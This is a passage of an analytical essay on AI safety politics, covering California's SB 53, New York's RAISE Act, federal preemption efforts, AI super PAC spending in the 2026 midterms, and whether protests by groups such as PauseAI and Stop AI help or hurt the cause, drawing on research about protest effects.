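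The law lets each developer set its own safety limits instead of requiring a particular level of safety. A developer can loosen its limits later, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. But breaking a published promise can now be illegal, which partly fixes the weakness of the voluntary commitments that Google DeepMind and others made.

Only the state attorney general can sue, and the penalty is small. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer just big enough to count as large under the law. A single fine would give a developer little reason to keep a promise that delayed a profitable model, but bad publicity or repeated fines might give it more.

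The public will also see only part of what developers report. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and from January 2027 the state must publish an annual summary that doesn't identify companies. Some serious events don't count as incidents. For example, a developer has to report the theft of a model only if it leads to death or injury.

SB 53's supporters told legislators that its requirements were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". That probably helped the bill pass, but it also gives reason to doubt that the law changed much at the most careful companies. The law matters more for a developer that never promised to take these measures or wants to abandon its promises.

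### How New York's bill shrank

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored by state senator Andrew Gounardes and assembly member Alex Bores, in June 2025. City & State New York (2025) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul then offered to replace it with a text almost identical to California's. She reportedly threatened to veto the bill otherwise, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* notes that some of the industry groups lobbying her had held fundraisers for her.

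Legislators accepted much of the California text but kept some of their own. Hochul had wanted to give developers 15 days to report an incident, but legislators kept their 72-hour deadline and conceded on fines. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that developers must still publish a safety plan, but no longer have to do so before they release a model.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE, as first passed | RAISE, final version |
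|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bans unreasonably dangerous releases** | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| **Deadline for reporting incidents** | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| **Maximum fine** | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30%, mainly for violations that cause harm | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027. As in California, ordinary people can't use it to sue a developer, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*.

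The most important addition may be a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the office can write further rules, so it could strengthen the law without another vote. But Culpepper expects lobbyists to follow this kind of detailed work after voters have lost interest.

California's law both helped and hurt the campaigners in New York. It gave Hochul a text that another governor had already signed, which made it harder for her to refuse to sign any AI law. But it also gave the industry a weaker law to ask for.

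### Federal attempts to override the states

Companies that lose in a state legislature can ask Congress to override the state's law, a step called preemption. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Forty attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a five-year version with Ted Cruz, the provision's main supporter in the Senate, and then abandoned the deal. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision.

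Senators opposed preemption less strongly than the vote suggests. Cruz himself voted to remove the provision once he knew he had lost. The real contest took place in the days before the vote, and campaigners had powerful help from state officials who didn't want to lose their authority.

Supporters of preemption have kept trying. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, describes an attempt that November, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) covers most of the later ones:

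| Date | Attempt | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Republicans circulate new preemption language in Congress | Congress didn't pass it |
| December 2025 | Trump orders the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and withholds some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones | In force, but an order can't repeal a state law |
| March 2026 | The White House asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | No law |
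| June 2026 | A bipartisan House draft would preempt state laws on AI development for three years | The sponsors replaced it with a narrower bill |
| July 2026 | The Federal Trade Commission proposes a statement that federal rules override conflicting state AI laws | EPIC argues that the agency has no such power |

These attempts can influence states even if they never become law. In 2024, Colorado passed a broad act on the use of AI in important decisions such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the act with a weaker one based on giving people notice. EPIC complained that the new version removed many safety and testing requirements. The state's businesses had opposed the original act for two years, so the lawsuits may not have been decisive.

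The main AI bill in Congress is now the FRONTIER Act, from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the sponsors' June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The version they introduced in July would preempt less, barring states from placing new duties on developers only in the areas of openness about risks, outside audits and incident reports. Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes independent audits, credited the change to "substantial engagement and feedback" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases.

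Those three areas cover much of what SB 53 and RAISE do. But in November, Trahan proposed to let states keep any law that protects people more than the federal one. The bill would also go further than either state law in an emergency. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a cabinet secretary could restrict a model to prevent an imminent catastrophe, and a developer that disobeyed could be fined up to $10 million per violation per day.

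Congress has not voted on the FRONTIER Act, which LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists as pending in committee. The bill will expire when the new Congress begins in January, so its sponsors would have to introduce it again. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats will then control both chambers. But Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that Trump can veto anything stricter than he wants. If every member voted, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so campaigners would need many Republicans. Londono, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, hopes this will lead to light regulation.

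### Is a patchwork of state laws a problem?

AI companies argue that they could face fifty different sets of state rules for a product they sell everywhere. Small companies would be least able to afford the cost of complying with them all. A large state could also end up setting policy for the whole country, although only its own residents can vote its legislators out.

The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, told California's legislators that SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk was vague, that published safety reports could help attackers find a model's weaknesses, and that strict rules could drive development to other states or abroad.

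The argument about small companies is weak against SB 53, because most of the law's duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The two state laws are also similar enough for a developer to obey both, for example by reporting every incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours in an emergency. The industry has a better case against laws like Colorado's original one, which applied to many ordinary businesses that use AI. Its case would also be stronger if one state required something that another prohibited.

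Campaigners mostly object to a federal law that cancels state rules without replacing them with anything as strong. They don't always object to preemption itself. SB 53, for example, bars California's cities and counties from making their own rules on how developers manage catastrophic risk.

### Money in the 2026 midterms

The industry has also tried to influence who writes the laws. Super PACs focused on AI spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Most of the money came from two rival networks.

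Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. It started in August 2025 with about $100 million. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million, and OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife were among its biggest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with the Public First network, on condition that it didn't spend the money on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million.

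Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, who ran for Congress in New York City after co-writing the RAISE Act. He lost the Democratic primary in June to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. By Sledge's count, the two networks spent $21.3 million on Bores, or 42% of their primary spending.

The networks were more cautious in the general election. Leading the Future spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. In late October, Sledge calculated that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The table lists the main contests in which either network took a side. Its figures come from Stan and from White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026).

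| Contest | What the networks spent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: $8.1 million against Bores. Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: $4.1–4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary | Buckhout won the primary but lost in November |
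| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary | Marques won the primary but lost in November |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in his primary | Ricketts won both |

*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that neither the AI nor the cryptocurrency super PACs lost any races in safe seats.

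### Why the results are hard to read

A super PAC can achieve a high win rate by backing favourites, without changing any result. Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC whose methods the AI networks copied, advertised a success rate of about 92%. White found that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, for a total of 84 wins in 92 races (91%). Chance alone would have produced about nine wins in the 18 competitive races.

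Donating to a likely winner can still make sense for a company. The money may buy goodwill with a legislator who will later vote on AI bills, and spending millions against Bores may discourage other legislators from writing such bills. Election results can't show whether either tactic worked, but legislators' votes over the next two years will be better evidence.

Some reports of the industry's defeat also mix AI money with cryptocurrency money. White writes that the two industries spent $74.7 million on the losing side of competitive races, but more than $64 million of that was cryptocurrency money in the Ohio Senate race.

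We can't learn much from the results about what voters think of AI, either. In every race in the table between a Democrat and a Republican, the Democrat won in November, whichever network had helped the Republican. Democrats also won Senate seats in Texas and Kansas this year, so Graham might have lost in South Carolina even if nobody had mentioned AI. Her opponent did call her "Data Center Darline", and on the same day voters rejected data centres in most local ballot measures. The nickname shows that her opponent's campaign thought AI would hurt her, but it isn't evidence of how many votes changed.

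The Bores race is a slightly better test because both candidates belonged to the same party. Public First outspent Leading the Future almost two to one and still lost. But the winner, Lasher, also supported AI safety, so the industry defeated a critic without electing an ally. The result is little evidence that money alone decides these races. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

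The Bores race was not a contest between the industry and the public, because Anthropic, a leading developer, backed Public First, the richer side. Anthropic may sincerely want stricter laws, but it could also benefit from rules that its competitors would find harder to follow. Campaigners who rely on such an ally may struggle to win laws that the ally opposes, such as a halt to training.

### Places where support hasn't produced a law

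The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, but campaigners have had to keep defending it. Companies lobbied to delay the requirements for high-risk systems, and the technical standards they were supposed to follow weren't ready. The EU then postponed those requirements.

Industry has had far more access than civil society groups to the officials involved. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, counted 97 meetings about AI held by senior European Commission officials in 2023. Of these, 84 were with industry and 12 were with civil society groups.

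The amendment that delayed those duties also banned apps that make fake nude images of people. The ban began to apply this week, according to "AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying" (European Commission, December 2026). Public anger may work better for winning a ban on something everyone can picture than for protecting a long list of technical duties.

In Britain, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election. It still hasn't passed them, despite the parliamentarians ControlAI has won over. The government controls most of parliament's timetable, so backbenchers can embarrass ministers but rarely pass a law without their support. ControlAI has changed what many parliamentarians are willing to say, which is an achievement for such a small group, but it hasn't yet put enough pressure on the government to end the delay.

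The boldest American proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. The bill, which has not passed, would outlaw AI that far exceeds human abilities, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal department to oversee the technology. "Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI..." in the libertarian magazine Reason (November 2026) objects that the list of forbidden traits would cover existing systems. Casar has since said his priority for the next Congress is a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

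Most Americans want more regulation of AI, but they may not want this bill. A popular general idea can fail when it becomes a specific law with organised opponents, as in Gilens and Page's findings. McDaniel (2026) found in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI development than before, but warned that regulation might not come quickly.

### Do campaigners need more advocates or more research?

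Some people who worry about catastrophic risk think their field does too much research and too little advocacy. They argue that researchers already know of many cheap precautions that developers don't take, such as outside audits and incident reports, and that there isn't enough political pressure to make companies take them. By one estimate, about three people research American AI policy for every one who advocates for it.

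SB 1047 gives this view some support. By 2024, campaigners had already turned audits, shutdown plans and a ban on dangerous releases into a bill that the legislature passed. They failed because they couldn't persuade the governor to sign it, and another research paper on audits probably wouldn't have changed that. Bargaining also weakened New York's first bill, and there is no sign that anyone had found its stricter rules to be mistaken.

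But research helped SB 53 pass. Newsom had asked for a law based on evidence, and the experts' report gave him recommendations he could support. He may also have used the report as an excuse to sign a weaker bill, but even then it helped Wiener get part of what he wanted. In Europe, companies had a good argument for delay because the technical standards were unfinished, and more protesters couldn't have written them.

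Britain's experience suggests that a choice between research and advocacy can be too simple, because it also matters whom advocates persuade. ControlAI has done a great deal of advocacy there, and ministers still haven't acted. Another hundred supportive backbenchers might make less difference than one minister who wants the bill, or a few thousand voters in marginal seats who care about it.

The balance also depends on which law campaigners want next. They could demand larger fines or compulsory audits in California now, because legislators have already seen the wording. A law that set a minimum level of safety would be harder to write, because it would have to name the tests a model must pass and the scores that would block its release. Researchers don't yet agree on tests that could rule out a catastrophe.

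## Does protest help or set back the cause?

When sympathetic legislators can't get a law passed, campaigners can protest. AI protests have grown from two people in 2023 to about 1,000 in November 2026. That is still far fewer than the million or more who marched for gun control after the Parkland shooting. Some people who share the protesters' fears think a protest movement will do more harm than good.

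### From two people to a thousand

PauseAI UK held its first protest in 2023, outside Google DeepMind's London office. Only two people came, one of them Joseph Miller, who now runs the group (Foot (2026), *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*). That October, campaigners called protests in seven places in six countries, according to the organisers' notice *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever*. They planned another for 1 November at Bletchley Park, where governments were holding the first international summit on AI safety (*Updates from Campaign for AI Safety* (2023)). These early protests were small, though independent counts are hard to find. By spring 2025, PauseAI UK's largest protest had still drawn fewer than 50 people, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*.

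In September 2025, a handful of activists in the San Francisco Bay Area, Britain and India went on hunger strike. Transformer notes that these strikes targeted developers, whereas climate activists have used hunger strikes to press governments. Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of the more confrontational group Stop AI, sat outside Anthropic's offices and asked the company to stop developing advanced AI. Michael Trazzi asked Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to commit to halting new frontier models if the other leading developers did the same.

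Neither company stopped, though Hassabis later said he would support a pause in principle. PauseAI counted this as a win, writing "one down, two to go" on the event page for its next London march. But the statement commits him to nothing unless everyone else stops too, and he may have held that view before anyone went on hunger strike.

The next march took place on 28 February 2026. PauseAI joined Pull the Plug, a new group that campaigns on the harms AI is already causing, and they walked past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google. They wanted the head of every AI company to support a pause on the same conditional terms. Estimates of the crowd vary a lot:

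- Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* gives about 300 at the peak.
- PauseAI (2026) gives "more than 300".
- Pull the Plug gives 500 over the whole day, including a discussion held afterwards.
- A volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) claims "thousands".

The first three could all be right, since people came and went, but the fourth is almost certainly wrong. Miller himself calls the figure of 300 highly uncertain because the crowd had become too big to see all at once.

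American protests against developers have been smaller. Transformer estimated that a March rally outside Anthropic drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. In September, about two dozen gathered outside a technology conference, according to Torrez (2026) in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*. On 20 October, a new group called Irreplaceable organised "Freeze AI Now" walkouts in 50 cities and college campuses to demand action from Congress. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reported about two dozen people at the one outside OpenAI. If that turnout was typical, which is a guess, about 1,200 people took part nationwide.

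Data centres draw more protesters. *Tech CEOs want the world to embrace AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites a Reuters count of 142 demonstrations against data centres in 42 states in July.

The largest AI protest so far was PauseAI UK's march from the BBC to Downing Street on 21 November. CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA* and Mills's (2026) *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* both put attendance at about 1,000, but neither says who counted. Two weeks later, Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion led hundreds of people along the same route.

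| Protest | Target and demand | What the target has done |
|---|---|---|
| Hunger strikes, September 2025 | Developers: stop, or agree to stop if others do | Carried on; Hassabis later backed a pause in principle |
| London, February 2026 | Heads of AI companies: back a pause in principle | Nothing that anyone has traced to the march |
| US walkouts, October 2026 | Congress: freeze AI development and regulate it | Passed no freeze |
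| London, November 2026 | British government: a law and a treaty to pause frontier AI | Passed no law, though two weeks is too soon to judge |

If turnout doubled every seven months, as Miller estimates, February's 300 marchers would have become about 710 by November, so the latest march beat the trend. But he also says that turnout depends heavily on organising effort, and that some of February's crowd came through Pull the Plug. Foot suggests news coverage as another explanation. In September, tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK within days, after news stories about AI agents hacking companies and a warning of a 10% chance of human extinction by the end of the decade. This news may have increased turnout more than the earlier marches did.

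### Do protests change votes?

It is hard to tell whether a protest changed anything, because protests tend to be larger where people already agree with the protesters. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) used rainfall to get around this problem. On 15 April 2009, the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending, held rallies across the US, and rain kept people away from some of them. The paper compared counties where it rained with counties that were equally likely to have rain that day but stayed dry, so the difference in turnout was close to random.

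The dry counties had bigger rallies, and afterwards they had stronger local Tea Party groups, more residents who agreed with the movement, and more who voted Republican in the 2010 elections. Each extra protester was associated with 7 to 14 extra Republican votes. Members of Congress also voted more conservatively if their districts had held larger rallies.

This is unusually good evidence that a protest can matter, but only if rain affected politics solely through the rallies. The political scientist Jonathan Mellon has listed nearly 200 things that other studies link to the weather, and some of them could also have affected politics. Unlike AI protesters, the Tea Party had friendly television coverage and a major party willing to run its candidates.

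Even if the same ratio applied in Britain, November's 1,000 marchers would correspond to 7,000 to 14,000 votes, an average of 11 to 22 in each of the 650 constituencies, which would worry very few members of parliament. The finding about local groups is more encouraging for a small movement, because a good rally can leave behind people who keep organising. *One year of PauseAI UK* puts the number of volunteers who reliably turn up at only about 100.

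Most protests probably have less effect than the Tea Party's. *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States* (Gethin and Pons, 2024) studied 14 American movements between 2017 and 2022, including those on guns, climate and immigration. It compared surveys from before and after each wave of protest, and compared places that had many protesters with places that had few. The protests caused a burst of online interest but, with one exception, had almost no effect on opinions or votes. The exception was the Black Lives Matter protests after the police killing of George Floyd, which were among the largest in American history. AI marches are far smaller than most of the protests that failed to change opinion.

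Tactics can also decide which side a protest helps. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), the political scientist Omar Wasow examined black-led protests in the US between 1960 and 1972. Counties near nonviolent protests moved toward the Democrats by 1.6 to 2.5 points in presidential elections, and newspapers and politicians talked more about civil rights. When protesters used violence, the discussion shifted to crime and disorder. Wasow also used rainfall to estimate the effect of the unrest after Martin Luther King's assassination in April 1968. He found that the unrest moved white voters toward the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 points, probably enough to give Richard Nixon the presidency.

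That range is wide, so the estimate is uncertain. Violence also doesn't always push voters the same way. Enos, Kaufman and Sands (2019) found that local voters became more willing to spend money on public schools after the 1992 Los Angeles riot. Wasow's nonviolent protesters often faced police dogs and beatings in front of cameras, treatment that PauseAI's protesters have not faced. Much of the sympathy Wasow's protesters won came from the contrast between their nonviolence and the police violence.

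### Can extremists help moderates?

Some activists accept that blocking a road makes them unpopular but expect it to help the rest of their movement. Researchers use the term "radical flank effect" for the help or harm that a movement's extreme members do to its moderate ones.

In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff ran six experiments in which people read about protesters who behaved either moderately or in more extreme ways, such as blocking a highway or vandalising property. Extreme tactics reduced people's support for the movement and, in five of the six experiments, their sympathy for its cause. This happened largely regardless of their politics.

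Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) then tested whether one group's radical tactics affect support for a separate, moderate group in the same movement. In two experiments with 2,772 people, on animal rights and climate change, participants supported the moderate group more when they had also read about a group with radical tactics, because the moderates looked more reasonable by comparison. Radical demands alone didn't have this effect, which counts against Holly Elmore's argument that a demand for a complete halt makes licensing sound reasonable.

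A real protest gave similar results. In November 2022, the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, London's orbital motorway, for several days. Social Change Lab surveyed the same 1,415 people before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and it rose more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. The survey had no comparison group of people who hadn't heard about the protest, so other news could have caused part of the change.

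Cathy Rogers, a researcher at Social Change Lab, gave Transformer another example. Insulate Britain blocked major roads to demand better-insulated homes. The public disliked the tactic, and the group said it had failed. But moderate groups working on insulation found it easier to be heard, and policy changed. Rogers doesn't think this always happens. She warns that violence in particular can leave a whole movement "tarnished".

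### Blockades, a lockdown and a firebomb

Stop AI is the AI movement's closest equivalent to Just Stop Oil. It wants a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, and its members have blocked the entrances to OpenAI's San Francisco offices, where police arrested several of them. PauseAI, by contrast, doesn't allow its members to break the law.

In November 2025, OpenAI locked down those offices over a threat that an activist had purportedly made. Early reports described him as a senior member of Stop AI. The group said that it had already expelled him after he renounced nonviolence, and that it had warned the police. Both Stop AI and PauseAI condemned all violence.

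On 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, and Transformer reports that he was carrying a manifesto with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Police also arrested two people over shots fired at the house within the next two days, though they had no reported connection to the 20-year-old.

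Nobody seems to have measured what the attack did to public opinion. Many people on Reddit and Instagram joked about it or approved, but people who post about a firebombing aren't a representative sample. Support for AI regulation rose between December 2025 and October 2026, so the attack didn't cause a lasting collapse in support. It could still have slowed the rise, or damaged PauseAI's reputation without affecting views on regulation.

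Muñoz and Anduiza (2019) measured how a riot affected support for 15-M, a large and mostly peaceful protest movement, using a survey that was already under way when the riot broke out in Barcelona in 2016. People interviewed after the riot were 12 percentage points less likely to support the movement than people interviewed before it. Support fell mainly among people with weaker ties to the movement, and core supporters hardly changed their minds. If Americans reacted the same way, violence would drive away the casual sympathisers whom AI campaigners most need to recruit.

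The experiments also differ from real life, because Simpson's participants read about two clearly separate groups. A newspaper reader who learns that the man accused of attacking Altman's house had posted on PauseAI's server might not separate him from PauseAI at all.

### The case against a movement

Anton Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates when the public can tell them apart. His objection rests partly on his doubt that the public could do this in AI safety, where protest groups and policy organisations may share funders. An opponent could then blame a think tank for the behaviour of a protester it has had no contact with.

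Inflammatory rhetoric has already caused some trouble for one moderate organisation. The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman to run its public engagement and parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would want to shut AI down.

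Leicht's second argument is that useful AI policy changes as quickly as the technology, and a mass movement would struggle to keep up. If campaigners had built a movement around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, he argues, their demand would now be unworkable. Experts can drop an outdated proposal, but members of a mass movement often see a change of demand as betrayal. They also can't see the risk of extinction going down, whereas road safety campaigners could count deaths and move from seat belts to speed limits. Leicht therefore expects easier causes, such as hostility to big technology companies, to take over.

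He also thinks that organising public anger makes it less persuasive. When the Senate voted 99–1 against blocking state AI laws in 2025, senators believed that the opposition was genuine. If AI safety donors had spent the previous year building a populist movement, supporters of the block could have dismissed the angry phone calls as paid for. Leicht would rather fund narrow groups that speak for a particular constituency, such as Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against AI-generated child abuse images.

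There is some evidence that protests drift in the way Leicht expects. One speaker at the February march, an academic who had won a lawsuit against Apple, talked about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. Some signs outside OpenAI in October read "Water For People, Not Data Centers". Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved into AI safety, also worries about this. Nguyen told Transformer that a broad alliance would "be overwhelmed by passionate people" who misunderstand the problem, and cited arguments over data centres' water use.

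### Why others want one anyway

Rogers replies that many technical and policy experts underestimate how well the public can understand complicated subjects. She thinks the climate movement benefited from groups using different tactics, from local campaigns to shareholder activism, because they agreed on the overall goal of limiting warming. She isn't sure that AI's critics could agree on a goal, but suggests that regular meetings might help.

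PauseAI's answer is to let people join for any reason as long as they support its proposed solutions, according to Felix De Simone of PauseAI US. Miller adds in *One year of PauseAI UK* that a group with its main demand in its name can't easily water it down. This addresses the fear of takeover well, but the fear of outdated policy less well. The name commits PauseAI to a pause without specifying which models it should cover, and Miller leaves the details of a treaty to other organisations.

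Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First makes a more practical argument. He told Transformer that Congress will legislate on AI one way or another, and that whichever groups have organised will shape the result. If he is right, Leicht's preferred alternative, expert advocacy with unorganised public support, may not be available for long. AI safety groups can't prevent a movement by declining to join it, because data centre opponents, unions and Irreplaceable are already mobilising.

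Britain also gives some reason to doubt that protesters discredit everyone around them. After three years of PauseAI marches, more than 70 parliamentarians pressed the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support international safeguards on superintelligence, according to IBTimes UK's *Burnham Urged To Back Kill Switch for Superintelligent AI* (2026). Perhaps the marches kept others from joining, but they can't have done much damage. British protesters have been polite and lawful, though, so this is weak evidence of how politicians would react to a British equivalent of Stop AI.

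### Staying out of party politics

PauseAI and its critics both worry that AI safety could become one party's cause, as climate change did in the US. De Simone says AI campaigners must avoid this "at all costs", and PauseAI UK sticks to a single issue and politically neutral language. Avoiding partisanship seems possible, since voters haven't yet split sharply by party over AI.

The October walkouts could make this harder. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists partners including the Women's March, the Sunrise Movement, National Nurses United and a group called Schools Drop ICE. Most are well known on the left, and the list has no comparable set of conservative groups. A Republican who fears superintelligence might reasonably feel out of place. But those organisations have members and experience, and a walkout in 50 places would have been difficult without them.

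Neutrality between the parties also has a drawback. The Tea Party rallies worked largely by producing Republican votes, and Republican politicians responded to the threat from their own side. A movement that belongs to neither party has to make candidates from both parties afraid of losing. The essay *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* suggests building a coalition around opposition to the concentration of power instead, since people can share that position for different reasons. This might attract libertarians as well as trade unionists, though the partners the essay suggests include No Kings, a protest movement against Trump.

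### How could anyone tell that a march worked?

Neither a sympathetic headline nor a politician's statement the following week shows that a march changed anything. Suppose Burnham announces an AI bill in January. PauseAI could point to November's march, but the 70 parliamentarians' letter to him and September's alarming news stories both came before the march. PauseAI's case would be stronger if the bill contained something that only the marchers had asked for.

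Opinion polls won't settle the question either, because an ordinary poll probably wouldn't detect a one-point shift in opinion caused by a march. Researchers could do better by interviewing the same people before and after a protest, as Social Change Lab did with Just Stop Oil, and including people who had heard nothing about the protest.

The American walkouts offer a better opportunity because they took place in many towns on the same day. Researchers could compare the rainy towns with the dry ones. With crowds of two dozen, any effect on votes would be too small to detect, but the comparison might show whether more people in the dry towns joined a local group or contacted their member of Congress. Organisers would need to count their crowds honestly, including the small ones.

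The effects of lobbying are easier to trace, and other people can check the modest results that PauseAI UK reports. When Trazzi questioned the group's claims about its influence, Miller named three MPs who he believed had used its notes in a debate, and one who had proposed its amendment to a cybersecurity bill. He also admitted that only two MPs and one member of the House of Lords had attended a film screening in parliament.

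The best evidence would be minutes or emails showing that a minister or executive changed plans after discussing the protests. The British government normally keeps its cabinet papers closed for 20 years, but a lawsuit might make a developer's emails public sooner.
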